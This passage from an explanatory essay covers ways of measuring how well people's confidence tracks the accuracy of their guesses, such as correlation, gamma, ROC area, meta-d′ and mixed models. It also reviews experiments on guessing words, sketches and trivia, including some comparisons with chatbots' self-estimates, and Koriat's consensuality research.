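A narrow range of ratings lowers r. Suppose a researcher kept only the 60 guesses that Eva rated at 30% or 60%. Her hit rates at those ratings would still be 20% and 40%, but r would drop from 0.44 to 0.22. A test with only moderately hard gaps can also lower r, because it gives people little reason to use the ends of the scale.

A test that mixes very easy and very hard gaps raises the correlation, r. In the sentence sets described by Nair and Oh, people guessed the word 91%, 20% or 1% of the time, depending on how helpful the opening was. Suppose someone had those hit rates and rated every guess at 91%, 20% or 1% to match the opening. With equal numbers of each kind, their r would be 0.80, even though they couldn't tell right from wrong guesses among openings of the same kind. Noticing which gaps are easy is a skill, and perhaps the most useful one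 in word guessing. But if one person had an r of 0.80 on this test and another had 0.44 on ordinary prose, that wouldn't show that the first judges better.

Very easy words lower r for a different reason. If Eva got 95% of her guesses right, and her ratings for right guesses and for wrong guesses were each spread as before, the factor √(H(1 − H)) would fall from 0.47 to 0.22. Her r would fall from 0.44 to 0.22, even though her ratings would distinguish her right guesses from her wrong ones just as well.

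Making a very hard task easier often has the opposite effect. Rahnev compared easier and harder versions of two-option perceptual tasks and found that r rose strongly as the task got easier. This makes sense because lucky guesses are most common when accuracy is near chance. He excluded participants who were right more than 95% of the time, so the results don't cover the range where errors become rare.

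Random error in the ratings also weakens the correlation. *Accounts of the confidence-accuracy relation in recognition memory* (Busey, Tunnicliff and colleagues, 2000) lists this noise, within and between people, as one possible reason why memory studies often find low correlations. Someone who rates the same feeling of confidence sometimes as 50% and sometimes as 70% will have a lower r than someone with the same feelings who rates them consistently.

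### Gamma and the area under the ROC curve

The correlation treats the step from 10% to 20% confidence as equal to the step from 80% to 90%. Some measures avoid this assumption by using only the order of the ratings. One of these, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, is the most widely used measure in research on how people judge their own memory, as Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues explain in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy* (2014).

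To calculate gamma, pair each of Eva's 34 right guesses with each of her 66 wrong ones, which makes 2,244 pairs. In 1,452 pairs, the right guess had the higher rating. In 312, the wrong guess did, and the other 480 were ties. Gamma leaves out the ties:

gamma = (1,452 − 312) / (1,452 + 312) = 0.65

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows what share of the right and wrong guesses someone would keep by trusting only those rated at or above a given cutoff. If Eva trusted only guesses rated at 90%, she would keep 14 of her 34 right guesses (41%) and 6 of her 66 wrong ones (9%). Lowering the cutoff to 60% would keep 76% of the right guesses and 36% of the wrong ones. At 30%, the figures would be 94% and 73%. Plotting these pairs of percentages and joining the points gives the curve. The area under it is 0.75, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right guess has a higher rating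 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Changing Eva's data in various ways shows how the three measures differ:

| Change | r | Gamma | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| She halves every rating | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| She says 10%, 85%, 90% and 95% instead | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| She gets 95% right, with the same spread of ratings among right and wrong guesses | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
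| The researcher keeps only her 30% and 60% guesses | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| The researcher merges her four ratings into "low" and "high" | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When Eva stretches the scale or errors become rare, r changes but gamma and the ROC area don't. Merging her ratings into two levels throws information away, so a measure of useful information should fall. The ROC area does fall, but gamma rises because it ignores ties, and the newly tied pairs include many that she had ranked wrongly or only just correctly. This is a reason to be wary of comparing gamma between studies with different scales.

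Every measure in the table depends on the task. In Rahnev's comparison, gamma rose by 3.0 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions, the ROC area by 2.3 and the correlation, r, by 1.3, so r was the least affected by difficulty of the three. It was the most affected when he recoded the ratings to make people look generally more confident, rising by 0.8 standard deviations, while the ROC area rose by 0.5 and gamma fell by 0.6. Recoding that puts many different ratings into the top level changes r, although halving or shifting every rating does not.

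### Meta-d′ and why it doesn't suit missing words

Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is meant to separate discrimination from performance on the task. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats a decision between two options as a judgement based on noisy evidence. In this theory, d′ measures how well someone tells the options apart. It is 0 at chance and about 1 for someone who is right 69% of the time and doesn't favour either option.

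The theory also predicts how well confidence would separate right from wrong answers if a person used all the evidence behind their decisions. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the ratings the person actually gave. Dividing it by their real d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as the theory predicts, and 0.5 means they are only as informative as it predicts for someone with half the d′. Rahnev warns that a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that information was lost between decision and confidence, because mixing difficulty levels and other factors can also shift it.

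The M-ratio depended only weakly on difficulty in Rahnev's data, and he still recommends it as the default measure. But it requires a task with two answer options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know? (2026)* explains that if a researcher applies the formula to open answers by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 however good or bad the person's self-judgement is. The software Ranjan describes in *metasignal* (2026) calculates all 17 measures that Rahnev compared, but only for two-option tasks.

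Meta-d′ could therefore be used when people choose between "blunt" and "sharp", but not when they fill in "hive". Even for foreign words, it would often be unreliable. A score of 55% to 58% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.25 to 0.4, and dividing meta-d′ by such a small number gives an unstable ratio. Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1. Hayakawa and Marian's listeners reached that level only in French, Romanian and Spanish.

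Rahnev also recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. The correlation between scores from the two halves of the data averaged 0.42 across all 17 measures with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. These results all come from perceptual tasks, and he notes that research has yet to confirm them for memory and other areas.

### Mixed-effects models and the problem of shared items

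Researchers usually calculate r or gamma for each person, then test whether the average differs from zero. Murayama and colleagues show that this test can produce far too many false positives, because everyone answers the same items.

Suppose confidence is unrelated to accuracy across all possible gaps, but a researcher happens to pick ten gaps where the ones that feel easy are also the ones people get right. Nearly everyone's gamma will then tend to be positive. Testing a thousand people instead of fifty only makes this chance result look more convincing, because they all still see the same ten gaps.

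In simulations with no true relationship between confidence and accuracy, the standard test should have given a false positive 5% of the time. When items differed in difficulty, it gave false positives in more than 30% of simulated experiments in the worst cases. This happened with gamma, r and the signal detection measures. The false positive rate rose with the number of people and fell with the number of items. Murayama and colleagues then took real answers from 50 people who had studied 40 word pairs, and replaced the confidence ratings with random ones that were similar from person to person. The test using gamma gave false positives 15% of the time.

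Their solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between people and differences between items at the same time. If p is the chance that a given person gets a given item right, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + person + item + (b + slope) × confidence

The "person" term accounts for some people being better at the task, the "item" term for some items being easier, and the "slope" term for confidence being more informative in some people than in others. The researcher first subtracts each person's average rating from their ratings, so Dev's preference for high numbers doesn't affect the result. The main result is b, which measures how strongly the odds of being right rise with confidence. In the simulations, the model's false positive rate stayed close to 5%, and the model was generally about as good as the usual test at detecting real relationships.

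For one person, the formula reduces to ordinary logistic regression. Eva's odds of being right multiply by about 1.45 for every extra 10 points of confidence, compared with 1.18 in the real word-pair data. The formula multiplies the odds by the same amount for each extra 10 points, which fits Eva's table well but won't fit everybody's.

A mixed model can also include people for whom gamma can't be calculated, because they got everything right or gave every item the same rating. In one vocabulary experiment that Murayama and colleagues reanalysed, this ruled out 25 of 52 participants, mostly because they had remembered every word in question. We can't tell from these participants' answers whether their own confidence was informative, but the answers help to show which items were easy.

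Researchers can also add other predictors to the model. In one example, 91 people rated how much they liked 16 ice-cream flavours and later tried to recall them. People seemed more likely to remember the flavours they liked more, but the effect was no longer reliable once the model included how familiar each flavour was. In a cloze study, the researcher could add each word's cloze probability. That would show whether a person's confidence carries any information beyond how popular the guess is with everyone else.

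### When guesses can be partly right

Pearson's formula also works if guesses are scored by similarity, so that "couch" gets 0.8 for a missing "sofa" instead of 0. The result can differ a good deal from the one for exact matches. Suppose someone makes four guesses with 90%, 60%, 50% and 30% confidence. The guesses at 90% and 50% are exactly right, the one at 60% is a near miss that scores 0.8, and the one at 30% scores 0.1. With exact scoring, r is 0.58. With similarity scores, it is 0.76, because the guess at 60% no longer counts as completely wrong.

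As with calibration, the scoring has to match the question the person was asked. The limit on r described earlier, which assumes perfect calibration, applies only to ratings that are probabilities of being right.

Gamma can also handle similarity scores, by checking whether the closer of two guesses had the higher confidence rating. The ROC area needs a cut-off that divides guesses into right and wrong, and the choice of cut-off can change the result a lot. *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions* describes an experiment in which people rated their emotions and the researchers used four standards to decide which ratings were accurate. For emotional arousal in the first session, the average ROC area was 0.50 under one standard and about 0.40 under each of the other three. The same people's confidence therefore looked uninformative under one standard and misleading under the rest.

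Some researchers use the biserial correlation, which assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and counts as right when that strength is above a fixed threshold. It estimates the correlation between confidence and this hidden strength. For Eva, it is 0.57, compared with an ordinary r of 0.44. The assumption is plausible for memory, where a word may be more or less firmly learned, but harder to justify for a gap in a novel, where even a strong guess such as "hive" can be wrong.

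### How precise is r?

With few guesses, r is very imprecise. The usual way to find a 95% interval is to convert r to ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), using the natural logarithm. The converted value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of guesses. For an r of 0.44 from 20 guesses, the converted value is 0.47 and its standard error is 0.24. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval from about 0 to 0.74.

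If Eva had stopped after 20 guesses with the same r, her confidence might have been nearly useless or extremely informative. With 100 guesses, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.59, and about 250 guesses would narrow it to 0.1 on either side of r. These figures are rough because the method was designed for two continuous quantities, and Eva's accuracy on each guess is either 0 or 1. The method also requires independent guesses, so a researcher can't justify a narrow interval by pooling 50 people's guesses at the same 20 gaps and setting n to 1,000.

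### What to report besides r

Researchers should first say whether they calculated the correlation across each person's guesses, across people or across items. If they averaged the correlations of many people, they should also report how widely these varied, how many guesses each person made and how many people they had to leave out. They should give the standard deviation of the ratings, the overall hit rate and the scoring rule alongside r, because all three affect it.

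Mean confidence and a table of hit rates at each rating supply the information about calibration that r leaves out. An ROC area is a useful check on whether r is low only because the ratings are unevenly spaced or errors are rare. With the table of her ratings alongside, Eva's results would fit into a few lines:

Eva guessed 100 missing words and got 34% exactly right. Her confidence averaged 47%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so she was overconfident by 13 points (95% interval roughly 5 to 21). Across her guesses, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.44 (roughly 0.27 to 0.59), and the ROC area was 0.75. The correlation would also have been 0.44 if she had been perfectly calibrated on the same four groups of guesses, so it doesn't measure her overconfidence.

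## What have experiments found when people guess words and rate their confidence?

In most experiments, people could tell their better guesses from their worse ones, but the results conflict on whether people are overconfident. Real experiments usually report only some of the numbers we have for the imaginary Eva. Several of the experiments closest to word guessing date from the 1950s and 1960s, tested ten people or fewer, and provide little evidence about discrimination. The recent experiments had more participants, but their tasks are less like guessing a word in a text.

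### Words flashed on a screen

When Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the field in 1976, they knew of only one study that had measured calibration when people produced the answers themselves. In that study, Adams's 1957 experiment with flashed words, the pooled ratings of the ten participants showed gross underconfidence all along the scale.

The 4,000 ratings came from only 400 combinations of a person and a word, so they are weaker evidence than 4,000 independent ratings would be. People may have held back high ratings because they knew they would see the word again, or they may have recognised the word but raised their confidence too slowly as the picture got clearer. The ratings from the tenth flash could help to decide between these explanations, because by then nobody had a reason to hold back, but the pooled curve combines them with the other ratings.

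By 1976, the only replication of such extreme underconfidence came from one person in an experiment by Swets, Tanner and Birdsall (1961). Four people listened for a signal in noise, and each rated 1,200 trials on a scale with defined probabilities. Their calibration curves differed greatly, and only one was even remotely well calibrated. Adams's curve is for a whole group, so it could hide individual differences just as large.

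### Words heard through noise

In an experiment by Clarke (1960), listeners heard one of five words through noise, guessed which word it was, and rated their confidence by picking one of five ranges of probability. All five listeners appeared well calibrated when their results were averaged over the five words. But they tended to be overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clearer ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect.

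These listeners also had far more preparation than most people who take a cloze test. They completed 12 practice tests of 75 items each, and after every test they checked whether the right percentage of their answers fell in each range. Their good average calibration therefore shows how well people can judge their guesses when they have a small set of words and plenty of feedback, but it doesn't show how well they do without help.

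Clarke also varied the noise and the number of possible words. With four words to choose from, the calibration curves were nearly identical at different noise levels. With 16, listeners appeared well calibrated when the noise was fairly weak but became overconfident when it was stronger. Perhaps they didn't allow for all the other words they might have confused with the one they chose. If so, overconfidence could be worse in a cloze task, where thousands of words are possible, but that is a long extrapolation from 16.

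Pollack and Decker (1958) had listeners rate their confidence on a six-point verbal scale that ran from "Positive I received the message correctly" to "Positive I received the message incorrectly". Such a scale can show whether the same rating meant the same accuracy in different conditions, but not whether listeners were overconfident. Averaged over three listeners, accuracy at each rating was the same at every noise level.

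However, this stability disappeared when the researchers separated easy, medium and difficult words. At the same rating, listeners were generally right more often about easy words than difficult ones, and more often in weak noise than in strong noise. Average accuracy at each rating can still be stable if the mix of words given that rating changes with the noise.

For example, suppose listeners give the same fairly confident rating to 100 words in strong noise and to 100 words in weak noise:

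| | Easy words | Difficult words | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 56 right of 80 (70%) | 8 right of 20 (40%) | 64 of 100 |
| Weak noise | 34 right of 40 (85%) | 30 right of 60 (50%) | 64 of 100 |

When the listeners feel fairly confident, they are more accurate in weak noise on both kinds of word, but their overall accuracy is the same because they give this rating to many more of the difficult words in weak noise. This is another case of Simpson's paradox, and it shows why a stable calibration curve doesn't prove that people adjust their confidence correctly to the difficulty of each word.

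In a second experiment, Decker and Pollack filtered the noise at two different frequencies. The change shifted the calibration curves of two listeners but not the third. Three listeners are too few to show which response is typical.

Few similar experiments followed because calibration wasn't the main subject of these ones. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether confidence ratings would give the same ROC curves as yes-or-no answers, which take longer to collect in sufficient numbers. By 1966, the answer was generally yes, and verbal ratings were good enough for that purpose, so researchers in this field stopped using probability scales and studying calibration.

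### Radio operators who rated every word

The US Army had a practical reason to study confidence, because if radio operators could mark the doubtful words in a transcript, analysts would know which parts to trust and which recordings to replay. Stichman (1967), in *Relationship of Expressed Confidence to Accuracy of Transcription by Operational Communications Personnel*, tested eight experienced operators on one-syllable words mixed with noise that was stronger than the speech, equally strong, or weaker. The operators wrote down about 20% of the words correctly when the noise was stronger and 88% when it was weaker.

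Each operator transcribed 6,000 words over three days and rated his confidence in half of them from 1 to 5. Under the instructions, a 5 meant that he would bet a large sum on the word, a 3 meant that it was one of two words he could have chosen, and a 1 meant that he wouldn't think of betting on it. If the ratings were ideal, the share of words that were right would be 0% at a rating of 1, 25% at 2, 50% at 3, 75% at 4 and 100% at 5.

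For each of the eight men, accuracy rose with every step of the confidence scale. They got 82% of the words they rated 5 right, and 10% of those they rated 1. The average increase was about 18 percentage points per step, compared with an ideal of 25. Rating the words didn't make the transcripts less accurate.

The results are convincing evidence of overconfidence at the top of the scale, but not of the underconfidence that Stichman also sees at the bottom. For an operator who felt 10% sure, the nearest rating was 1, which stood for 0%. We would therefore expect a well-calibrated person who rounds to be right about 10% of such words. At the top, rounding would turn anything from 87.5% upwards into a 5, so an accuracy of 82% is still too low.

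The tetrachoric correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.78 across all three noise levels. Stichman calculated it by dividing the ratings into high and low and assuming that both the ratings and the answers reflect hidden continuous quantities. A tetrachoric correlation is usually higher than the ordinary correlation, r. If half the words were right and half the ratings were high, 0.78 would correspond to an r of about 0.57, so it isn't directly comparable with Eva's 0.44.

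Within each noise level, the tetrachoric correlation was only about 0.5. Part of the operators' success came from noticing how noisy the recording was, and the rest from telling clearer words from less clear ones in the same amount of noise. Both abilities help an analyst, but the lower figure is a better measure of how well people judge single guesses, because the higher one depends on how widely the experiment varied the noise.

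The operators' transcripts and ratings were both better than those of soldiers without communications training in an earlier study. This doesn't prove that experience improves self-judgement, because the two groups may have differed in other ways, and hearing the words better would itself make mistakes easier to recognise. A later study of people with normal hearing, *Assessment of a Measure of Response Confidence for a Speech Recognition Task* (Dundas, 2009), also found that simple tools can measure listeners' confidence consistently.

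### Recalling the other half of a pair

In the US Air Force study by Nicol and colleagues, people tried to remember which word went with a nonsense syllable. The task tests memory, but people who don't remember have to guess, so their confidence ratings can show whether they know they are guessing. Across four series of experiments, 180 people made 11,200 attempts. Most lists paired each of 32 syllables with one of four or eight words, such as the names of colours or trees, so a blind guess had a 25% or 12.5% chance of being right.

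Participants' accuracy was almost exactly at chance when they circled 1, for a mere guess, and high when they circled 5. This held even for people whose total scores were no better than chance. They remembered very little, but they could still pick out the few answers they knew.

After a second look at the list, people remembered more and gave higher ratings. Their accuracy in the middle of the scale also came closer to the line the researchers considered ideal. People remembered colour names better than tree names and gave them higher ratings on average (3.49 compared with 3.19).

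Confidence didn't always follow performance. In one series, people remembered fewer of the real pairs when the researchers added syllables that had no partner. Their average confidence was slightly higher, though not reliably. The effect on memory did not appear in two other series, so this is only weak evidence that people overlook this kind of interference.

Participants can judge their accuracy much more easily in this task than when filling a gap in a sentence, because there are only four or eight possible answers. Someone who has forgotten the pair knows they are guessing among a few words, whereas a reader who fills a gap with "hive" has a good reason for the choice and can still be wrong.

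### Guessing what a sketch shows

A more recent experiment let people answer with any word. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues had 164 people play a game like Pictionary. Players had 15 seconds to guess what each sketch showed, and amateur artists had drawn each one in 20 seconds. After five practice sketches with feedback, players guessed 20 more without feedback and rated their confidence in each guess from 0% to 100%. They also estimated their score out of 20 before and after these 20 sketches.

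On average, people got 12.4 sketches right. They had predicted 13.1 before the game and estimated 12.9 after it, so they were overconfident by only about 4 percentage points before and 2 after. Individual errors were much larger. Players' predictions missed their scores by an average of 3.0 sketches, and their later estimates missed by 2.4.

Some of the error in the predictions was unavoidable because scores on 20 sketches vary by chance. Even a player who knew their long-run accuracy on such sketches was 62% could still be off by as much as 1.7 sketches on average.

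People also discriminated well between their right and wrong guesses, with an ROC area of about 0.8. This is the best evidence of good discrimination in a task where people produce a word. But the sketches ranged from easy to fairly hard, and a player has much better reason to be confident after recognising a drawing of an owl than after thinking of a plausible next word.

### Trivia, predictions and second thoughts

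Cash and colleagues also tested people on trivia and on questions about life at an unnamed university. Most of these questions asked whether one figure was higher or lower than another, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Although these tasks didn't involve guessing words, people made the same judgements before and after them as they did with the sketches, so they are a useful check on the sketch results.

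The researchers gave the same tasks to several chatbots, which played the sketch game 30 times each and the two quizzes 100 times each. They collected the chatbots' answers for the sketches in May and June 2024, for the trivia in January and February 2025, and for the university questions in March 2025. Newer models have since replaced all these chatbots.

| Task | Player | Right | Expected before | Estimated after |
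|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
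| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

With the sketches, people's estimates of their own performance became more accurate, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini became less accurate. Cash and colleagues concluded that people can learn about their own performance during a task in a way that chatbots can't. The rest of the table makes this conclusion doubtful, because people lowered their estimates after all three tasks. This made their estimates more accurate when they had started too high, but their average estimate for the trivia had been good beforehand and was clearly too low afterward. People may have learned something about their answers, or a series of difficult questions may simply make them more pessimistic.

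Even for the sketches, the evidence for learning is mixed. The individual estimates moved closer to the true scores by a statistically reliable amount, but an earlier poster version of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* reports that the fall in average overconfidence could have been chance. Both Claude models estimated their trivia scores more accurately afterwards than before, so not all the chatbots got worse.

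People estimated that they got 9.7 trivia questions right, which is strange because blind guessing would give 11. They may have counted only the answers they thought they knew and forgotten that about half of their pure guesses would be right too.

The ROC area for people was 0.50 on the trivia and 0.52 on the university questions, so their confidence in a single answer was almost useless for judging whether it was right. But they got only about half of the answers right, and most of those may have been lucky guesses.

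People answered 52% of the questions correctly on both quizzes, but before starting they expected to get 51% right on the trivia and 60% on the university questions. So overconfidence depends on the kind of question as well as on accuracy.

Two prediction tasks gave similarly mixed results. During the 2023–24 American football season, 502 people predicted the winners of professional games. They were right 60.6% of the time and expected 58.7%, so they were slightly underconfident. In March 2024, 106 people predicted the winners in nine Oscar categories. They got 3.7 right on average and expected 4.3. The ROC areas were low, at 0.52 for football and 0.58 for the Oscars.

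ChatGPT-3.5 was well calibrated on the football task and not reliably overconfident on the Oscars task. Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, was somewhat overconfident on the football task. On the Oscars task, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's predicted score exactly matched its average score. With at most 15 runs per chatbot on these tasks, small biases would have been hard to detect.

### Deciding when to interrupt

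In some quizzes, players show their confidence by when they choose to answer. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, held live contests in which a moderator read out clues that got easier. A team could press a buzzer and answer at any point, but waiting for an easier clue risked letting its opponents answer first. One question about Van Gogh's self-portraits began with an obscure clue about an artist who used genetic samples from Van Gogh's family, and ended by mentioning the bandaged ear.

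The contests involved 17 teams of experienced human players and three language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct. The 93 matches produced 1,749 records of when teams answered and whether they were right. The human teams didn't state their confidence as percentages, so buzzing in to answer is the only sign of it.

Fifteen players also worked through 35 to 40 other questions more slowly. After each clue, they wrote down a guess and said whether they would buzz. This provides more information than the live contests because it includes guesses people would have kept to themselves. For most questions, players would have buzzed on more than half of their correct guesses, while the models would have buzzed on fewer than 45% of theirs. People were also typically less likely than the models to buzz on a wrong guess.

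Most human players were less accurate than the best models after the same number of clues, but they chose better moments to answer. Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated. In the terms used for Eva's guesses, the players' timing is mainly evidence of better discrimination. The players did not give their confidence as percentages, so nobody can calculate whether they were overconfident.

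A team may have reason to buzz even when it thinks its answer is probably wrong. In the Van Gogh example, a right answer earned ten points and a wrong early one lost five. If p is the chance of being right, buzzing gains 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above one third. Waiting for another clue would make the answer more likely to be right but give the opponents more time. The best moment to buzz therefore depends on the score and the other team as well as on confidence.

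The comparison also favoured people in several ways. Question writers saw the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5, and revised their clues until it failed on all but the last sentence or two, while keeping the clues clear to humans. The researchers used games with easier questions to set how confident each model had to be before it buzzed. The human players were enthusiasts who had practised deciding when to buzz. Even so, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject category.

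Players also noticed that the models' mistakes were stranger than their own. One model answered a question about a work of philosophy with the name of a children's book. People's wrong guesses usually stayed within the right subject, which may help them judge how much they know. But the models were from 2023 and 2024, so their mistakes are a poor guide to how current systems would compare with people.

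### The missing evidence on missing words

None of these experiments asked people to fill a gap in a sentence and then rate their confidence in the guess. Such studies are hard to find, although cloze tests are easy to run and would need only one extra question per gap. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) explains that each participant normally supplies one completion per context. Researchers calculate a word's probability from the whole group's answers, so they have had little reason to ask how confident each person was.

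In Cover and King's betting game and Shlegeris and colleagues' two-token choice task, players expressed something like confidence, but neither study produced a calibration curve for each player.

Judging by the related experiments, people would probably be good at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones on a cloze test that mixed easy and hard gaps, as they were with words in noise and with sketches. They would probably do less well if all the gaps were equally hard. In the Army study, people were much worse at telling right guesses from wrong ones within one noise level, even though some words still sounded clearer than others. A reader filling a gap lacks even that clue to which of several suitable words the author chose.

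The sentence sets described by Nair and Oh would be good material for testing this because their openings range from very helpful to unhelpful. If people rated their confidence in every guess, a researcher could calculate discrimination across all the openings and then separately for each kind. The difference would show how much of people's self-knowledge comes from noticing how helpful the opening is.

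It is much harder to predict whether people will be overconfident or underconfident. *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* reports that older studies of readers also found an average predictability of only 0.2 to 0.3, so well-calibrated ratings for ordinary text would have to average 20% to 30%. Someone who expected to do as well as with the sketches would be very overconfident, but someone as cautious as Adams's participants would not. None of these experiments proves that people overrate their guesses about missing words.

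The table below shows only people's results. For the tasks from *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, the direction comes from estimates of the total score, and the ROC areas come from the pooled ratings of single answers.

| Experiment and task | Scale | Direction of miscalibration | Strength of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams: flashed words | 0–100 in steps of ten | Strongly underconfident | No figure available |
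| Clarke: one of five words in noise | Five ranges of probability | Calibrated on average; overconfident on unclear words, underconfident on clear ones | No figure available |
| Pollack and Decker: words in noise | Six verbal levels | Cannot be determined | No figure available |
| Stichman: words in noise | 1–5, tied to bets | Overconfident at the top of the scale | Tetrachoric correlation 0.78 overall, about 0.5 within each noise level |
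| Nicol and colleagues: recall of paired words | 1–5, verbal | Cannot be determined | Good at the ends: chance accuracy at 1, high accuracy at 5 |
| *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*: sketches | 0–100% | Overconfident by 4 points before, 2 after | ROC area 0.79 |
| Same paper: trivia | 50–100% | Close to calibrated before, underconfident by 8 points after | ROC area 0.50 |
| Same paper: university questions | 50–100% | Overconfident by 8 points before, 4 after | ROC area 0.52 |
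| Same paper: football | 50–100% | Underconfident by 2 points | ROC area 0.52 |
| Same paper: Oscars | 20–100% | Overconfident by 7 points | ROC area 0.58 |
| Sung and colleagues: answers from clues | Buzz or wait | Cannot be determined | Better than the models at buzzing on right guesses and holding back wrong ones |

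## What is confidence in a guess based on?

People who guess the meaning of words in a language they have never heard have very little evidence to use, but they are more confident in some guesses than in others. The psychologist Asher Koriat began studying this confidence in the 1970s. His experiments suggest that people cannot directly sense whether a guess is right, and that their confidence comes from the same thoughts that led them to the guess.

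### Confident guesses about foreign words

In *Phonetic symbolism and feeling of knowing*, Koriat (1975) gave 55 native English speakers pairs of opposites in Thai, Kannada and Yoruba. They had to decide, for example, which of "tuun" and "luk" meant "deep" and which "shallow". They rated their confidence in each match from 1 (a wild guess) to 4.

The students got 58% of the matches right, which is better than chance. Their accuracy was 53% at a confidence rating of 1, 54% at 2, 60% at 3 and 66% at 4. The ratings helped to show which of a student's guesses were more likely to be right, but students who gave higher ratings on average weren't more accurate than the rest.

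Koriat first took this to mean that people are partly aware of natural links between sounds and meanings. But the word list allowed a simpler explanation. The students clearly agreed on the right answer for 21 pairs and on the wrong one for only seven, so anyone who felt sure of the answer most people chose would usually have been right.

To separate the two explanations, Koriat needed more pairs that most people get wrong. In 1976, he used the results of earlier studies to choose 85 pairs from six languages, and 100 students matched and rated them on the same scale. He then sorted the pairs by their consensual answer, which is the answer that at least 60% of the students gave, whether or not it was correct. For example, 94% correctly matched the Chinese words "ching" and "chung" with "light" and "heavy", but only 18% correctly matched the Hindi words "ranjida" and "khush" with "sad" and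 "happy".

| Consensual answer | Pairs | Accuracy at weak confidence (1 or 2) | Accuracy at strong confidence (3 or 4) | Correlation across pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 38 | 69.6% | 79.6% | 0.63 |
| None | 28 | 48.5% | 50.5% | 0.13 |
| Wrong | 19 | 34.5% | 24.2% | −0.43 |

Students were more likely to agree with the majority when they felt confident. The increase was about the same whether the majority was right (from 70% to 80%) or wrong (from 66% to 76%). Where the popular answer was wrong, accuracy fell by 10 points as confidence rose. If confidence had followed correctness, accuracy would have risen in every row.

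The last column compares each pair's accuracy with its average confidence rating. The negative figure means that, among the pairs most students got wrong, students tended to feel surest about the ones they got wrong most often.

Koriat later named this pattern the consensuality principle. He thinks the features of a word that attract most people to an answer also make each of them feel sure of it, not that people sense what others would answer. These features include more than obvious similarities such as word length or first letters. Those similarities affected both choices and confidence, but students still gave popular matches higher ratings when Koriat took the similarities into account.

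### How the choice of words changes the result

The overall relationship between confidence and accuracy depends on how many items of each kind a test contains. Suppose a researcher makes new tests from the pairs with a consensual answer, and people use strong ratings equally often for both kinds. The accuracy figures from 1976 would then give these results:

| Pairs with a right consensual answer to pairs with a wrong one | Accuracy at weak confidence | Accuracy at strong confidence |
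|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 61% | 66% |
| 1 to 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 to 3 | 43% | 38% |

The same people would seem to have some sense of when they were right on the first test and none on the second, while on the third they would seem more confident when they were wrong. The 1975 list resembled the first test, since a clear majority chose the right answer three times as often as the wrong one.

Confidence is still a useful guide when people's guesses are mostly good, but that is because the guesses are good. People can't rely on it to identify the items where their first idea is wrong.

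The same principle applies to general-knowledge questions. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat had 41 students answer 105 two-option questions, including many that he expected to mislead them. The correlation between confidence and accuracy, measured by gamma, averaged 0.47 on the 35 questions where the consensus answer was right and −0.24 on the 13 where it was wrong. On those 13, the students were right only 23% of the time, but their confidence averaged 69%. The pattern was similar for more and less knowledgeable students.

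### Agreement among a person's own thoughts

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, compares guessing to an opinion poll inside one person's head. Someone deciding whether the Japanese word "nibui" means "blunt" or "sharp" might think that it sounds soft, resembles "nibble", or simply feels like one or the other. In the model, people draw a handful of such considerations from a pool they largely share with others. Each consideration favours one option, and all count equally. People choose the option with more support, and they are more confident when the support is more one-sided.

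Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour "blunt", and each person draws seven. About 87% of people will then choose "blunt", with an average of 5.2 of their seven considerations supporting it. The other 13% will choose "sharp", with an average of only 4.3 supporting it. Six or seven considerations will favour "blunt" in a third of all samples, but "sharp" in only 0.4%. People who choose the popular answer will therefore tend to be surer of it, whether or not it is right, even though they don't know that it is popular.

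The number seven is partly guesswork. When people listed reasons for and against each answer, they gave about three per question, and Koriat assumed that they also had many other considerations they never put into words.

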